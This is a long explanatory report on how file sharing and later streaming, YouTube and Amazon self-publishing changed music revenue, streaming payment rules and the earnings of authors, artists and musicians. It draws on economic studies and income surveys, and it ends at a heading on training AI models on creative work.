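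Even one lost sale for every five downloads can add up to a large loss if people download a lot. In a later survey by Waldfogel, each downloaded song displaced 0.27 of a purchase, and students had downloaded 1.22 songs for every one they bought. The loss was therefore 0.27 × 1.22, or about 33% of sales. US sales had fallen by about 50% by then, so file sharing would explain roughly two thirds of the fall.

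Much of the public disagreement comes from confusing the percentage of sales lost to file sharing with the percentage of the decline in sales that it caused. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf wrote in *File-Sharing and Copyright* (2009) that piracy explained perhaps a fifth of the decline, according to many studies. Liebowitz objects that they mistook a 20% loss of sales for 20% of the decline. The number of recordings sold in the US had fallen by 22.5% by 2002, so a 20% loss would account for nearly all of the decline. He recalculated the results of twelve studies that found harm, including two of his own, and most implied that file sharing had caused the whole decline up to about 2005. In the two studies with later data, its share was around 70%.

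Seung-Hyun Hong's work is an important exception. Hong first estimated that file sharing caused all of the US decline up to 2002, but lowered the estimate to between 20% and 40% after accounting for differences between households that went online early and those that followed.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf attribute more of the decline to changes of format. Revenue had grown by about 75% after inflation in the 1990s, partly because people were replacing their vinyl and cassettes with CDs, which was bound to end. From 2003, Apple's iTunes store also let customers buy one song instead of an album. Liebowitz replies that cheaper downloads should have raised the number of recordings sold, but it fell by 54% in the US between 1999 and 2013. That fall is weaker evidence of piracy than it seems, because he counts ten single songs as one album. A customer who used to buy an album for one song, and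 now buys just the song, lowers his total without pirating anything.

Most economists now blame file sharing for much of the fall in revenue. Sales began falling just as Napster spread, and studies with different weaknesses repeatedly found that file sharing displaced sales. Even Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf accept that piracy contributed. File sharing probably caused most of the decline up to 2005 and a large but less certain share after that.

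Listeners gained more from file sharing than the labels lost. Rob and Waldfogel estimated that only a third of what their students gained from downloading came at the expense of producers. The rest was new value, from albums the students would never have bought at full price. File sharing gave rights holders worse terms than any search engine gave news publishers, but most of the benefit went to listeners and very little to Napster.

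### More new music from less money

Record companies warned that piracy would leave them unable to invest in new artists. The warning was plausible because they had been spending about a sixth of their revenue on developing artists and another sixth on promotion.

It is not easy to check. Counting albums says little, because only 2,050 of the 97,751 released in the US in 2009 sold more than 5,000 copies. Counting sales is no better, since an album as good as one from 1995 would have sold fewer copies in 2005 simply because of piracy. Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, tried three other measures of how good each year's music was:

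- how often critics later put it on lists such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums
- how often radio stations still played it between 2004 and 2008, allowing for the way songs fade with age
- how well it sold, with the same allowance for age

None of these measures shows a fall in quality after Napster. The critics' measure had been declining since the mid-1990s and levelled off after 2000, while radio play and sales both point to a marked improvement, according to *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (NBER, 2012). Critics also continued to praise new artists. About half of the artists on the website Pitchfork's list of the best albums of the 2000s had made their debut after Napster appeared, much the same proportion of newcomers as in earlier decades. Using digital sales in the US, Canada and 15 European countries, Aguiar and Waldfogel's *Even the losers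 get lucky sometimes* (2016) also found that music had improved since 2000.

The number of new albums also rose, by about 50% between 2000 and 2010 according to Waldfogel. This matches the count of rock albums in Discogs, a database that music fans compile. The market research firm Nielsen's count of all albums nearly tripled, from 36,000 in 2000 to 106,000 in 2008, before falling to about 75,000. But part of that increase came from distributors putting older foreign recordings on sale in the US for the first time, so 50% is the safer figure.

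The major labels released less than half as many albums in 2010 as they had around 2001. Independent labels added more albums than the majors cut. The independents' share of the artists on the Billboard 200, the weekly chart of bestselling albums, rose from 13% in 2001 to 35% in 2010. Nielsen's figures, however, show their share of sales steady at about 15%, because Nielsen credits each record to its distributor and the majors still distributed many of the independents' records.

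Waldfogel's explanation starts from how badly labels predict success. Perhaps one album in ten makes a profit. In his model, a label sees only a rough estimate of an album's appeal,

q′ = q + ε

where q is its true appeal and ε is a random error. The label releases the album if q′ is above a threshold, T, at which it expects to cover its costs. Piracy raises T, because each success earns less. Cheaper recording, distribution and promotion lower it.

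If labels could predict success perfectly, lowering T would add only albums worse than those already on sale, but when their predictions are poor, some of the extra albums become hits. As a hypothetical example, suppose a label releases 1,000 promising albums, of which 10% succeed, and rejects another 1,000, of which 5% would have succeeded. If costs fall enough for it to release all 2,000, the number of hits rises from 100 to 150, even though the average album gets worse.

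The cost of recording and releasing music fell sharply. A major label might spend $200,000 on recording a new pop act and $300,000 on promoting it, while a musician with a few hundred dollars' worth of software could now record at home and pay $9.99 to put a song on iTunes. Matador, an independent label, could profit from an album that sold about 25,000 copies, while a major label sometimes needed to sell half a million. Radio also mattered less. In 1991, 60% of the artists in the weekly top 25 received substantial airplay, compared with about 30% in 2010. Arcade Fire's *The Suburbs* won the Grammy for best album in 2011 and sold half a million copies, although it came out on a small label and got little or no airplay.

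### What the output figures leave out

Waldfogel has shown that the supply of music held up while revenue collapsed and recording costs fell. File sharing did not cause the fall in costs, and supply might have fallen if recording had stayed as expensive as before. There might also have been even more good music if recording had become cheaper without piracy. Waldfogel himself doubts that the result applies to films, which remain expensive to make.

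*When Economic Theory Fails* (Turkewitz, 2019) objects to the whole approach. Turkewitz, a former record industry executive, argues that popularity is no guide to cultural value, just as McDonald's sales don't prove that it serves the best food. This is a fair objection to the measures based on airplay and sales, but it doesn't apply to the critics' lists, which show no decline either. He also disputes that costs have fallen once promotion is included, and notes that labels were investing less. Lower investment is compatible with Waldfogel's account, in which less money pays for more records.

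Turkewitz's argument is stronger when he discusses the musicians. He says that the artists he talks to do not recognise a golden age, and he worries about those who can no longer afford to take a year off to write. Waldfogel's data do not show whether he is right, because the number of good albums could rise while the people who made them earned less from each one or paid for the recording with income from another job.

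The usual answer is that musicians could make up the loss with concerts, which complement recordings. Waldfogel cites two studies, by Marie Connolly and Alan Krueger and by Julie Mortimer, Chris Nosko and Alan Sorensen, which found that concert revenue rose after Napster. Mortimer and her colleagues also found that file sharing reduced album sales but increased the concert income of lesser-known artists, perhaps because more people had heard of them. It made almost no difference to the concerts of big stars.

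Small acts, however, started from very little. Krueger found that the top 1% of performers took 56% of all concert revenue in 2003, up from 26% in 1982, so most of the money in the growing concert business went to people who were already famous. Studies disagree on whether stars or small acts lost more record sales. David Blackburn found that the losses fell mainly on well-known artists, while Robert Hammond, in a later and larger study, found that piracy did more harm to smaller ones.

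The rise in total concert revenue therefore did not necessarily compensate the people who had lost record sales. A touring band with a young audience may well have gained more from concerts than it lost in record sales. But songwriters who did not perform had no tickets to sell, and labels received touring income only if their contracts gave them a share.

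## Platforms that pay creators: streaming, video and self-publishing since 2005

Lawsuits closed Napster without ending file sharing. Licensed services did more to reduce it, because they were at least as convenient. Daniel Ek and Martin Lorentzon founded Spotify in Sweden in 2006 and launched it in 2008. Listeners could play almost any song immediately, either free with advertisements or for a monthly fee without them. Record companies licensed the music and received most of the revenue. In the same years, YouTube began sharing advertising revenue with people who uploaded videos, and Amazon began paying royalties to authors who published their own e-books.

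Creators, or companies acting for them, agreed to these arrangements, so anyone who calls the platforms extractive has to show that the terms were bad and that creators had little choice but to accept them.

### Recorded music's recovery

Worldwide recorded music revenue rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $31.7 billion, according to the *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) from IFPI, the record industry's international trade body. Streaming accounted for 69.6% of that revenue. IFPI counts 837 million users of paid accounts, but fewer people pay, because members of a family plan share one subscription.

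Global recorded-music revenue reached its low point in 2014. IFPI's chief lawyer, Rechardt (2025), puts that year's revenue at $14 billion in *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*. IFPI's current figure is $13.1 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI’s Global Music Report 2026* (2026). The published figure for a given year changes between editions because IFPI recalculates past revenue at new exchange rates. The figures cover only what reaches labels, distributors and artists, not the platforms' share.

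For 1999, IFPI's *Global Music Report 2025* (2025) gives $21.9 billion, well below the $26.6 billion in older accounts. US consumer prices rose by 93% between 1999 and 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*, so $21.9 billion then is worth about $42.3 billion now. Revenue in 2025 was still about 25% below that. When Spotify writes, in *Your Questions, Answered* (2025), that the industry has far surpassed its 1999 peak, this is true only before inflation. (US prices are a rough guide to a world total, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.)

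Streaming also replaced some sales. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel, which found that streaming reduced piracy and that its revenue roughly made up for the sales it displaced. Streaming may therefore have added little to total revenue in its early years. The growth came as subscriptions spread. Spotify alone went from 15 million subscribers in 2014 to 263 million in 2024.

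### How a streaming service divides the money

Most services use a pro-rata pool. They set aside a fixed share of revenue and divide it by plays:

payment to a work = pool × (its plays ÷ all plays)

Spotify pays out roughly two thirds of its music revenue. About four fifths of that goes to the owners of recordings and one fifth to songwriters and their publishers. Spotify calculates these payments separately for each country every month, after subtracting taxes, card fees and some other costs. The table follows one song through an invented country with 1.5 million subscribers, who together play 2 billion songs in a month.

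| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Net subscription revenue | 1.5 million × $10 | $15,000,000 |
| Royalties | two thirds | $10,000,000 |
| Pool for recordings | four fifths | $8,000,000 |
| A song with 1 million plays | $8,000,000 × (1 million ÷ 2 billion) | $4,000 |
| The label keeps | 64.5% | $2,580 |
| The artist receives | 35.5% | $1,420 |

The songwriters and their publishers share another $1,000 from the smaller pool. The artist's 35.5% is the average share of revenue that the three largest record companies paid to artists in 2024, according to IFPI, up from 31.0% in 2016. Many contracts pay less. If the label has given the artist an advance, it normally keeps her share until it has recovered the money. An artist who releases the song herself through a distributor may keep nearly all of the $4,000.

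Suppose every subscriber now listens twice as much, but this song still gets a million plays. The pool has not grown, so the song earns $2,000. This is why musicians object to anything that inflates the total number of plays, most recently tracks made by AI. Complaints about Spotify often cite the rate per play, but it is a poor measure of how well a service pays, because a service whose customers rarely use it will have a high rate.

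### Paying by listener, and the 1,000-play rule

Under pro-rata payment, part of a light listener's fee goes to artists she never plays. If two subscribers each add $5 to the pool, and one plays a folk duo 100 times while the other plays a rapper 900 times, the duo gets $1 and the rapper gets $9. The main alternative, user-centric payment, divides each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber played, so each act gets $5.

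In *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023) conclude that the arguments for user-centric payment are powerful. They think pro-rata made sense when services could not divide revenue by individual listener. Theorists have not settled the question, though, and *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) favors pro-rata after testing how each method's payments respond when plays change.

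The choice of payment method seems to matter less in practice than the argument over it suggests. In *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024) simulated a switch to user-centric payment using 890 million plays by 154,505 users, and found that it took money mainly from rap and hip-hop, superstars and new releases. But a study by the French national music centre, which Spotify cites, found that artists outside the top 10,000 would gain at most a few euros a year on average. Moreau and colleagues also tested "artist-centric" payment, which is meant to favour professionals, and found that it did not significantly raise their pay.

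User-centric payment has a clear advantage against fraud because a fake account can never earn back more than its own subscription, whereas under pro-rata it can. In 2014 the American band Vulfpeck released an album of silence and asked fans to play it on repeat while they slept. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, considers a service that passes on two thirds of its revenue and a fake account that costs no more than the normal subscription. An artist with almost no real audience then makes a profit only if the account plays more than 1.5 times as much as the average user without the service noticing. Yu therefore thinks better detection could save pro-rata.

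Since April 2024 Spotify has also excluded tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months from the recording pool. The rule moves about $40 million a year from those tracks to all the others, and Spotify keeps none of it. In the invented country above, an excluded track would lose at most $4 a year, while the song that earned $4,000 would gain about $20. Spotify argues that such small payments rarely reached anyone, because distributors and banks have minimum withdrawals and fees. The economist Joost Poort, in CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023), replies that $40 million is still a lot of money to take from one group of rightsholders. The rule may also do nothing to prevent fraud. In Yu's model a low threshold doesn't affect cheats, and a slightly higher one makes them buy enough fake plays to qualify.

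### YouTube: from lawsuits to a share of the advertising

YouTube, which opened in 2005, had much the same legal problem as Napster, because its users uploaded a lot of film, television and music without permission. But US law gave YouTube more protection, through a "safe harbour" rule. Under this rule, a site that stores users' uploads is not liable for copyright infringement by those users if, among other conditions, it neither knows about the infringement nor profits from it. The media company Viacom still sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, and the two sides settled in 2014.

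The ban on profiting discouraged YouTube from selling advertisements. As late as 2009, fewer than 5% of its videos were eligible to carry them, according to *Creative Labor and Platform Capitalism* (Tang, 2025). Google, which had bought the site in 2006, could earn much more by reaching agreements with the copyright owners.

YouTube's solution was Content ID, introduced in 2007. A record label or film studio supplies copies of its works, and YouTube's software reduces each one to a digital fingerprint and compares it with every new upload. When the software finds a match, the owner can block the video, leave it up and track its views, or take the advertising revenue. Owners choose the revenue in more than 90% of cases, according to YouTube, which says it had paid them $12 billion through Content ID by the end of 2024. A label can earn money from a wedding video that uses its song, where once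 it would have had the video removed. However, Content ID is open only to owners with large catalogues, so an independent musician usually has to go through a distributor or request removals one at a time.

In 2007, Google tested a plan that gave people who uploaded their own work to YouTube 55% of advertising revenue and kept 45% for Google. YouTube's founders had at first opposed paying uploaders because they did not want money to be the motive. The 55% share still applies to ordinary videos. Unlike a music pool, this system pays each video from the advertisements shown with it, so another channel's success does not directly reduce its income. YouTube says it paid creators, artists and media companies more than $100 billion in the four years to September 2025.

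### Amazon's royalties and its subscription pool

Amazon opened its Kindle e-book store to self-publishing authors in 2007. Since 2010 it has paid them 70% of the price of books that cost between $2.99 and $9.99, after a small delivery charge based on file size, and 35% at most other prices. If the delivery charge on a $4.99 novel is 15 cents, the author earns 70% of the remaining $4.84, or $3.39. A traditional publisher typically pays an author 25% of what it receives for an e-book, which would be about 87 cents if the retailer passed on 70% of the same price. The publisher also pays for editing and a cover, which a self-published author has to buy or do without, and may pay the author an advance.

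Amazon also pays authors from a pool through Kindle Unlimited, which began in 2014 and lets subscribers read any number of the included books. Amazon first paid a flat sum each time a reader read a tenth of a book, which rewarded very short books, and in 2015 it switched to paying for each page read. The rate is usually a little under half a cent per page, so an author earns roughly $1.35 when a subscriber finishes a 300-page novel. The pool totals more than $500 million a year.

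Authors have less protection on Kindle Unlimited than musicians have on Spotify. Each month Amazon sets the size of the fund that pays them, without tying it to a published share of subscription revenue. Self-published authors who join must also sell the e-book only through Amazon for 90 days at a time.

### Who receives the payouts

Spotify paid more than $11 billion to the music industry in 2025 and has paid nearly $70 billion since it began, according to its annual royalty report. More than 1,500 artists generated over $1 million each in 2025, and about 13,800 generated at least $100,000. The 100,000th-ranked artist generated $7,300, compared with about $350 for the artist at that rank in 2015.

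These sums are what Spotify paid rightsholders, before labels and publishers took their shares. But Spotify provides only about 30% of recorded music revenue, according to its head of music (Hellman, 2026, *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We’re Building for Artists*), so most artists have other income from recordings.

Whether the spread of earnings looks healthy depends on who counts as an artist. About 71,000 artists generated $10,000 or more on Spotify in 2024. That is 0.6% of the nearly 12 million people with a song on the service, but over 30% of the 225,000 whom the company considers professional or seriously trying to become so. The 0.6% figure understates how well artists do, because most uploaders have released fewer than ten tracks. The 30% figure probably overstates it, because one of Spotify's measures of a working artist requires 10,000 monthly listeners, which excludes musicians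 who tried and failed to find an audience.

Online video and social media raise the same difficulty. TheWrap's *A 67% Majority of Creators Earn Less Than $10,000 per Year* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 5,095 creators by CreatorIQ and Influencers.club, in which 67% earned less than $10,000 a year from their content. For 62%, content was not their main source of income, so many of the low earners are presumably part-timers. CreatorIQ sells software for influencer marketing, and its respondents are not a random sample of creators. They also live in 100 regions, and $10,000 buys far more in some than in others. Because their earnings include payments from brands, the survey can't be used to work out how much the platforms keep. It does show that most people who make online content, even among those an industry survey reaches, do not make a living from it.

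### Do the platforms extract?

The best-known case against these platforms is *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), by the law professor Rebecca Giblin and the novelist Cory Doctorow. They argue that large companies place themselves between creators and audiences, make it hard for either side to leave, and then pay creators less than they could get in a competitive market. Because the harm comes from the companies' power over suppliers, it can occur even when customers pay low prices. Giblin and Doctorow also deny that stronger copyright would help, because creators who depend on these companies to reach an audience will have to sign the new rights away too. They propose instead to give creators the right to audit their royalties, the power to bargain together and a way out of old contracts.

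The book describes two chokepoints in streaming. The first is the major labels. Nobody can launch a popular music service without the catalogues of Universal, Sony and Warner, and the three companies used this power to get large advances and shares in Spotify. The second is Spotify itself, which artists could hardly stay off. The book also describes Content ID as a barrier to competition, since Google has spent more than $100 million on it and few rivals could afford to do the same.

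The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined part of this argument in its study *Music and streaming* (2022). It accepted that many musicians earn little. The top 0.4% of artists received over 60% of streams, and 12 million UK streams a year would earn an artist about £12,000. But it found that neither the labels nor the streaming services were likely to be making significant excess profits to share with creators. Artists' average royalty rate in new deals with the major labels had risen from 19.7% in 2012 to 23.3% in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the price of a subscription had fallen by more than 20% after inflation. The authority decided against a full investigation because more competition would probably not increase musicians' earnings.

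On this evidence, listeners gained most from streaming. This is a serious but incomplete reply to Giblin and Doctorow, because an industry can make modest profits and still divide its revenue unfairly between a label and a singer. The finding on streaming services is also dated, since Spotify made its first full-year profit in 2024, of about €1.1 billion. If Spotify had given all of that to rightsholders, its royalty payments would have risen by about 12%, which would not have turned many part-time musicians into full-time ones. Spotify keeps about a third of its music revenue, and says record shops kept 35% to 40% in the CD era.

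It is hard to call a music streaming service extractive when it has permission to use the songs, pays out two thirds of its revenue and adds over 100,000 new songs a day, even if some of the contracts behind it are extractive. The chokepoint argument fits Amazon better. Amazon sells most e-books in the United States, requires exclusivity from authors who want a share of its subscription pool, and sets the size of that pool itself. It does not report its e-book profits separately, so outsiders cannot check them as the British authority checked the music companies' profits.

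Tang makes a related complaint about YouTube, comparing its creators to Uber drivers, who depend on an algorithm they cannot inspect and terms they did not negotiate. In 2018, for instance, YouTube stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that had fewer than 1,000 subscribers or 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. These channels had been earning very little, but they had no say in the decision. Creators with large followings can reduce their dependence on the platform by selling subscriptions or merchandise directly, but this option is least useful to YouTube's lowest earners.

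## What writers, artists and musicians earned through the digital shift, 2000 to 2023

Spotify's payouts and Amazon's royalty rates show what platforms paid, but not a novelist's or session musician's total income. Evidence on creators' incomes comes from official employment statistics and from income surveys, most of them funded by creators' own organisations. Nearly all of this evidence predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it shows how creators were doing before generative AI could have made much difference.

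### British authors

The most cited figures come from four surveys funded by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for UK writers when others reuse their work. The surveys focus on "primary occupation" authors, who spend at least half of their working time writing. *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022) gives the following median earnings from self-employed writing for this group (half earned more than the median and half earned less).

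| Survey | Tax year | Median | Median in 2021 pounds | Share living wholly from writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2004/05 | £12,330 | £17,608 | 40% |
| 2014 | 2012/13 | £11,000 | £12,455 | – |
| 2018 | 2016/17 | £10,497 | £11,329 | 28% |
| 2022 | 2020/21 | £7,000 | £7,000 | 19% |

The median fell by 43% in cash and by 60% after inflation. Since the 2018 survey alone, it fell by 33% in cash and 38% after inflation. The inflation-adjusted figures are less certain. CREATe, the University of Glasgow research centre that ran the last two surveys, put the real fall since 2006 at 42% when it published the 2018 results. The 2022 report gives 36% for the same two surveys, presumably because it uses a different price index.

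The survey went to about 60,000 people, and 2,759 replied, fewer than 5%. Only 588 primary-occupation authors gave their writing income for the latest year, so the £7,000 figure is based on their answers. Thomas and colleagues warn that each survey reached a different set of authors, which makes comparisons over time uncertain.

The drop to 19% in the share living wholly from writing is particularly uncertain, because the researchers may have calculated the percentages differently in 2022. In the same table, the share of primary occupation authors who earn more than half of their income from writing falls from 65% in 2018 to 35% in 2022, but the report's other counts show no such fall. The 2018 survey had 1,192 primary occupation authors and 574 authors who earned at least half of their income from writing. In the 2022 survey, these counts were 582 and 309.

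Few of these authors lived on £7,000. With other work included, their median personal income was about £21,500, and their households had £45,000. Many writers can afford to write because they have a second job or a partner who earns more.

### Other surveys

American authors appear to be doing better. In the latest survey by the Authors Guild, the main US writers' organisation, the 5,699 published authors who replied had a median book income of $2,000 in 2022, or $5,000 with related work such as teaching and editing (Authors Guild, 2023). The trade magazine Publishers Weekly reports that book income was up 9% on 2018 after inflation, with full-time authors gaining 20% and part-time authors losing 4%.

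The $2,000 covers everyone who replied, and only 35% of them called themselves full-time authors. Those full-time authors had a median of $10,000 from books. The British median for all respondents was £2,000, which is a closer comparison for the $2,000 than the £7,000 is.

Self-published authors seem to earn more than authors with traditional publishers. *Indie Authors' Earnings 2023* (Thomas, Battisti and Saenz De Juano Ribes, 2023) analysed 2,261 replies from around the world and found a median of $12,755 in 2022 among those who spent at least half of their working time on writing and self-publishing. It describes this as almost 50% more than the £7,000 (about $8,800) that authors with traditional publishers earn. But the £7,000 is a British figure for 2020/21. The self-published authors' median for 2021 was $8,488, slightly less than $8,800, so most of their advantage may come from comparing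 different years.

Their 50% rise in one year is also doubtful. The survey collected income figures for both years in early 2023, and authors who had given up by then were less likely to answer. Anyone who started publishing late in 2021 would also have had little income that year. The table adds two British surveys, one of visual artists and one of freelance journalists.

| Group | Replies | Median income from the work | Change |
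|---|---|---|---|
| UK authors, primary occupation | 2,759 in all | £7,000 | −60% after inflation, 2004/05 to 2020/21 |
| US authors, all | 5,699 | $2,000, books only | +9% after inflation, 2018 to 2022 |
| Self-published authors, worldwide | 2,261 | $12,755 | +50% in cash, 2021 to 2022 |
| UK visual artists, primary occupation | 1,451 in all | £12,500 | −47.5% after inflation, 2010 to 2023 |
| UK freelance journalists, primary occupation | almost 500 in all | £17,500 | no earlier figure |

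The figures for visual artists come from CREATe's *New Report* (2024) and cover a year when image generators were already available. Before adjusting for inflation, the artists' median earnings fell 22%, from £16,000 to £12,500. The University of Glasgow's *Research into artists' earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities* (2024) puts the fall at 40%, which matches neither that figure nor the inflation-adjusted one.

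### How a median can fall when nobody earns less

Suppose five authors earn £2,000, £6,000, £12,000, £20,000 and £60,000 a year. Ten years later each earns 10% more, and four new authors who publish their own e-books earn £500, £1,000, £2,000 and £3,000.

| | The five at first | The same five later | All nine later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | £100,000 | £110,000 | £116,500 |
| Mean | £20,000 | £22,000 | £12,944 |
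| Median | £12,000 | £13,200 | £3,000 |

A survey of all nine would show that the typical author's income had fallen by three quarters, even though the original five were better off and the newcomers had money they did not have before.

The Authors Guild's previous survey, which covered 2017, showed a similar pattern. Publishers Weekly's *Breaking Down Financial Woes for Writers* (2019) reports that among authors who had been publishing since 2013, median income from all writing-related work rose 31%, from $6,250 to $8,170. With newer authors included, the 2017 median was $6,080, which is 3% below $6,250.

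The Guild nevertheless spoke of a crisis, because its median for 2009 had been $10,500. But its earlier surveys had covered a different group. Publishers Weekly's *New Guild Survey Reveals Majority of Authors Earn Below Poverty Line* reports that the 2015 survey had 1,674 respondents, all Guild members and 89% of them over 50. In the Authors Guild's *2022 U.S. Published Author Income Study* (2023), six organisations, including self-publishing services such as Draft2Digital, supplied 64% of the sample.

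Newcomers do not fully explain the fall in the median. The established authors' book income fell from $3,900 to $3,100 between 2013 and 2017, and they made up the difference with other work. Among the Guild's own members, book income fell by 41%. Peter Hildick-Smith, whose company conducted the survey, pointed out that total book revenue had stayed roughly level while the number of authors grew. If so, some newcomers were taking readers from established authors as well as lowering the median, and the five in the example above would have earned less.

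This problem affects the British surveys less because their main figures leave out people who write only occasionally. But the surveys define professionals by time spent writing, not by income, so a retired teacher who spends her days on a novel counts as one.

The publishing journalist Jane Friedman argues in *Author income surveys* that such surveys are hard to trust because respondents select themselves and many guess at what they earned. The surveys also mix novelists with academics and comedians. She notes that a third of respondents to the 2018 British survey were 65 or older, so some may have been writing less. She would prefer researchers to question the same writers every year and check their answers against documents.

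Most of these criticisms are fair, but they cast more doubt on the level of income than on the trend. Self-selection creates a false decline only if the kind of person who replies has changed. The fall up to 2018 was about 15% in cash terms, but more than a third after inflation. Friedman, who thought it looked more like "a rounding error" than a crisis, was comparing cash figures. She also cites a calculation that full-time American authors' median income rose by 13% between 2013 and 2017 if those who reported no income are excluded. That excludes hobbyists, but also authors whose publishers have dropped them.

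Mean and median earnings can also change by different amounts. Across all the British writers surveyed, the mean barely moved in cash terms, from £16,531 in 2006 to £16,096 in 2018, while the median fell from £4,000 to £3,000. The inflation adjustments in the two reports imply that the mean fell by between a quarter and a third in real terms, so CREATe's figure of 49% seems to be a mistake.

The mean held up better because a few people earn most of the money. In the 2018 survey the top tenth of writers earned about 70% of the total, and among self-published authors the top tenth earned 71%. The 2022 British report puts the top tenth's share at 47%, but that figure covers all personal income, including salaries from other jobs, so it does not show that earnings from writing became more equal.

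### Musicians and "The Creative Apocalypse That Wasn't"

In 2021, as streaming grew, the UK Intellectual Property Office also published a study of music creators' earnings. The best-known argument about musicians' incomes began earlier, in the United States, with the journalist Steven Johnson's August 2015 cover story for the *New York Times Magazine*, "The Creative Apocalypse That Wasn't". Johnson argued that musicians, writers and film-makers had fared fairly well in the years since Napster.

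Createquity (2016), an arts research site, summarises Johnson's evidence. The number of Americans whose main job was music had grown by 15% between 1999 and 2014, against 6% for jobs overall, and their average income had risen. Worldwide concert revenue had tripled, to $30 billion. But Johnson told The World's *Creative class isn't dead yet* (2018) that the numbers were not evidence of "a completely rosy, utopian scenario".

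The Future of Music Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for musicians, criticised his use of the figures. The data on the number of musicians came from the government's Occupational Employment Statistics, a survey of employers. Around 2009 the government began counting some school music teachers as "music directors and composers". The statistician Thomas Lumley checked the effect in StatsChat's *Changing who you count* (2015). The category included 390 people working in primary and secondary schools in the 2008 figures and 16,880 in the 2011 figures. Without the teachers, the number of musicians fell from 53,000 to 47,000, so a rise of 15% became a fall of 11%. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, who include many working musicians.

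Kevin Erickson (2015), writing for the coalition in *Musicians and the Digital Age*, added that Johnson had left out a fall in employment. Johnson had reported that the number of businesses run by or employing independent artists, writers and performers grew by almost 40% between 2002 and 2012, but the number of paid employees in those businesses fell by 30%, from 58,828 to 41,117. Erickson also doubted that concerts had made up for lost record sales. When the coalition asked musicians in 2012 how their touring income had changed over the previous five years, 28% said it had risen and 28% said it had fallen.

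In a reply reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Measuring The Creative Economy*, Johnson said that none of his critics had produced a source showing that musicians' mean or median income had fallen since 1999. That November the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts agency, used a better source, a household survey whose definition of a musician had not changed. According to Createquity's *Are you better off today than you were 15 years ago* (2016), musicians' share of the workforce had stayed about the same, and their average real income had grown faster than other workers'.

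Johnson was therefore wrong about the number of musicians but apparently right about their average income. Most musicians' incomes may still have fallen, since a few stars could have raised the average. Low earners who leave the profession can also raise it, because their incomes are no longer counted. The agency also found that investment in new music fell by 28% after inflation between 1999 and 2014, while investment in films, television and books held steady or grew.

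Official figures for American writers also look steadier than the surveys. The median full-time employee in the "writers and authors" category earned $797 a week in 2000 and $1,322 in 2023, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026). Consumer prices rose by about 77% in that time, so real pay fell by about 6%. From 2000 to 2022, it rose by about 5%. Real pay was therefore roughly flat for writers with a salary, which most novelists don't have.

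Artists can look prosperous because of a similar restriction. Demo Memo's *2.5 Million Artists in U.S. Labor Force* (2019) reports that American artists working full-time all year had a median income of $52,800 in 2012 to 2016, 18% more than the average worker. The figure, from the National Endowment for the Arts, excludes part-timers and includes architects and designers.

### What caused the decline

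The British authors' income fell too far for sampling alone to be a likely explanation, and the visual artists' survey also suggests a fall in income. Neither survey can show how much of the fall digital platforms caused. Economists could compare newspapers with and without a local Craigslist, but they have no group of authors unaffected by Amazon and the internet. Thomas and colleagues write only that the decline in authors' income "seems to be associated with" digital changes in creative labour markets.

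The pandemic's effect is easier to separate, because the 2022 survey also asked the same authors about the tax year before the pandemic. Their median income fell from £8,000 that year to £7,000 in the first pandemic year. The earlier figure, £8,207 in 2021 pounds, was already 53% below the 2004/05 level, so the pandemic can account for only a small part of the long fall. Before the pandemic, the median had been dropping by about 5% a year in real terms, and any loss that authors now blame on AI has to be measured against that trend rather than a stable income.

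Brexit probably hurt visual artists more. In their survey, 56.5% said demand from the UK or the EU changed afterwards, and nearly all of those said it changed for the worse.

Contracts changed as well. The share of primary occupation authors who said they had received an advance fell from 82% in 2006 to 69% in 2018. An author without an advance bears more of the risk if a book fails. CREATe also found that the share of authors with buy-out contracts, which pay once and give no royalties, rose from 25% in the 2018 survey to 32% in the 2022 survey. But median royalty rates in the 2018 survey had been stable, at 10% for hardbacks and 8% for paperbacks.

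Publishers deny that they are paying less. Dan Conway, chief executive of the UK Publishers Association, told The Bookseller that traditional publishers paid authors about £1 billion a year, more than ever. This could be true even if the typical author earns less, since the total may be split among more people or go mostly to bestselling authors.

The effect of contracts on authors' income is hard to separate from the effect of platforms. The Authors Guild argued in its 2017 survey report that Amazon, with 72% of online book sales, forces publishers to cut costs, and that publishers pass the losses on to authors. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Amazon also opened a market to writers whom publishers had turned down. In the Guild's latest survey, the median income of full-time self-published authors who had been publishing since at least 2018 rose 76% in four years, to $24,000.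 Amazon may have helped these authors while reducing the income of those with traditional publishers.

A fall in public funding, which has little to do with technology, may also have reduced authors' incomes. Primary occupation authors in Britain reported an average of £4,960 from grants and bursaries in 2006 and £730 in 2018. That would be a large loss for people on such low incomes, but the true fall was probably smaller, because the 2006 figures probably cover only authors who got a grant. The median grant that year was £3,450, so if the figures covered all primary occupation authors, at least half of them must have received one.

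In CREATe's (2024) survey of freelance journalists, only 7% of those whose main occupation was freelancing had ever received anything from the licensing agreements between press publishers and online platforms. Nearly half of the journalists surveyed assign their copyright to the news publisher, so when a platform pays to use their articles, the money goes to the publisher, and the journalist may have no claim to a share.

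## How models are trained on creative work, and the dispute over whether that is theft

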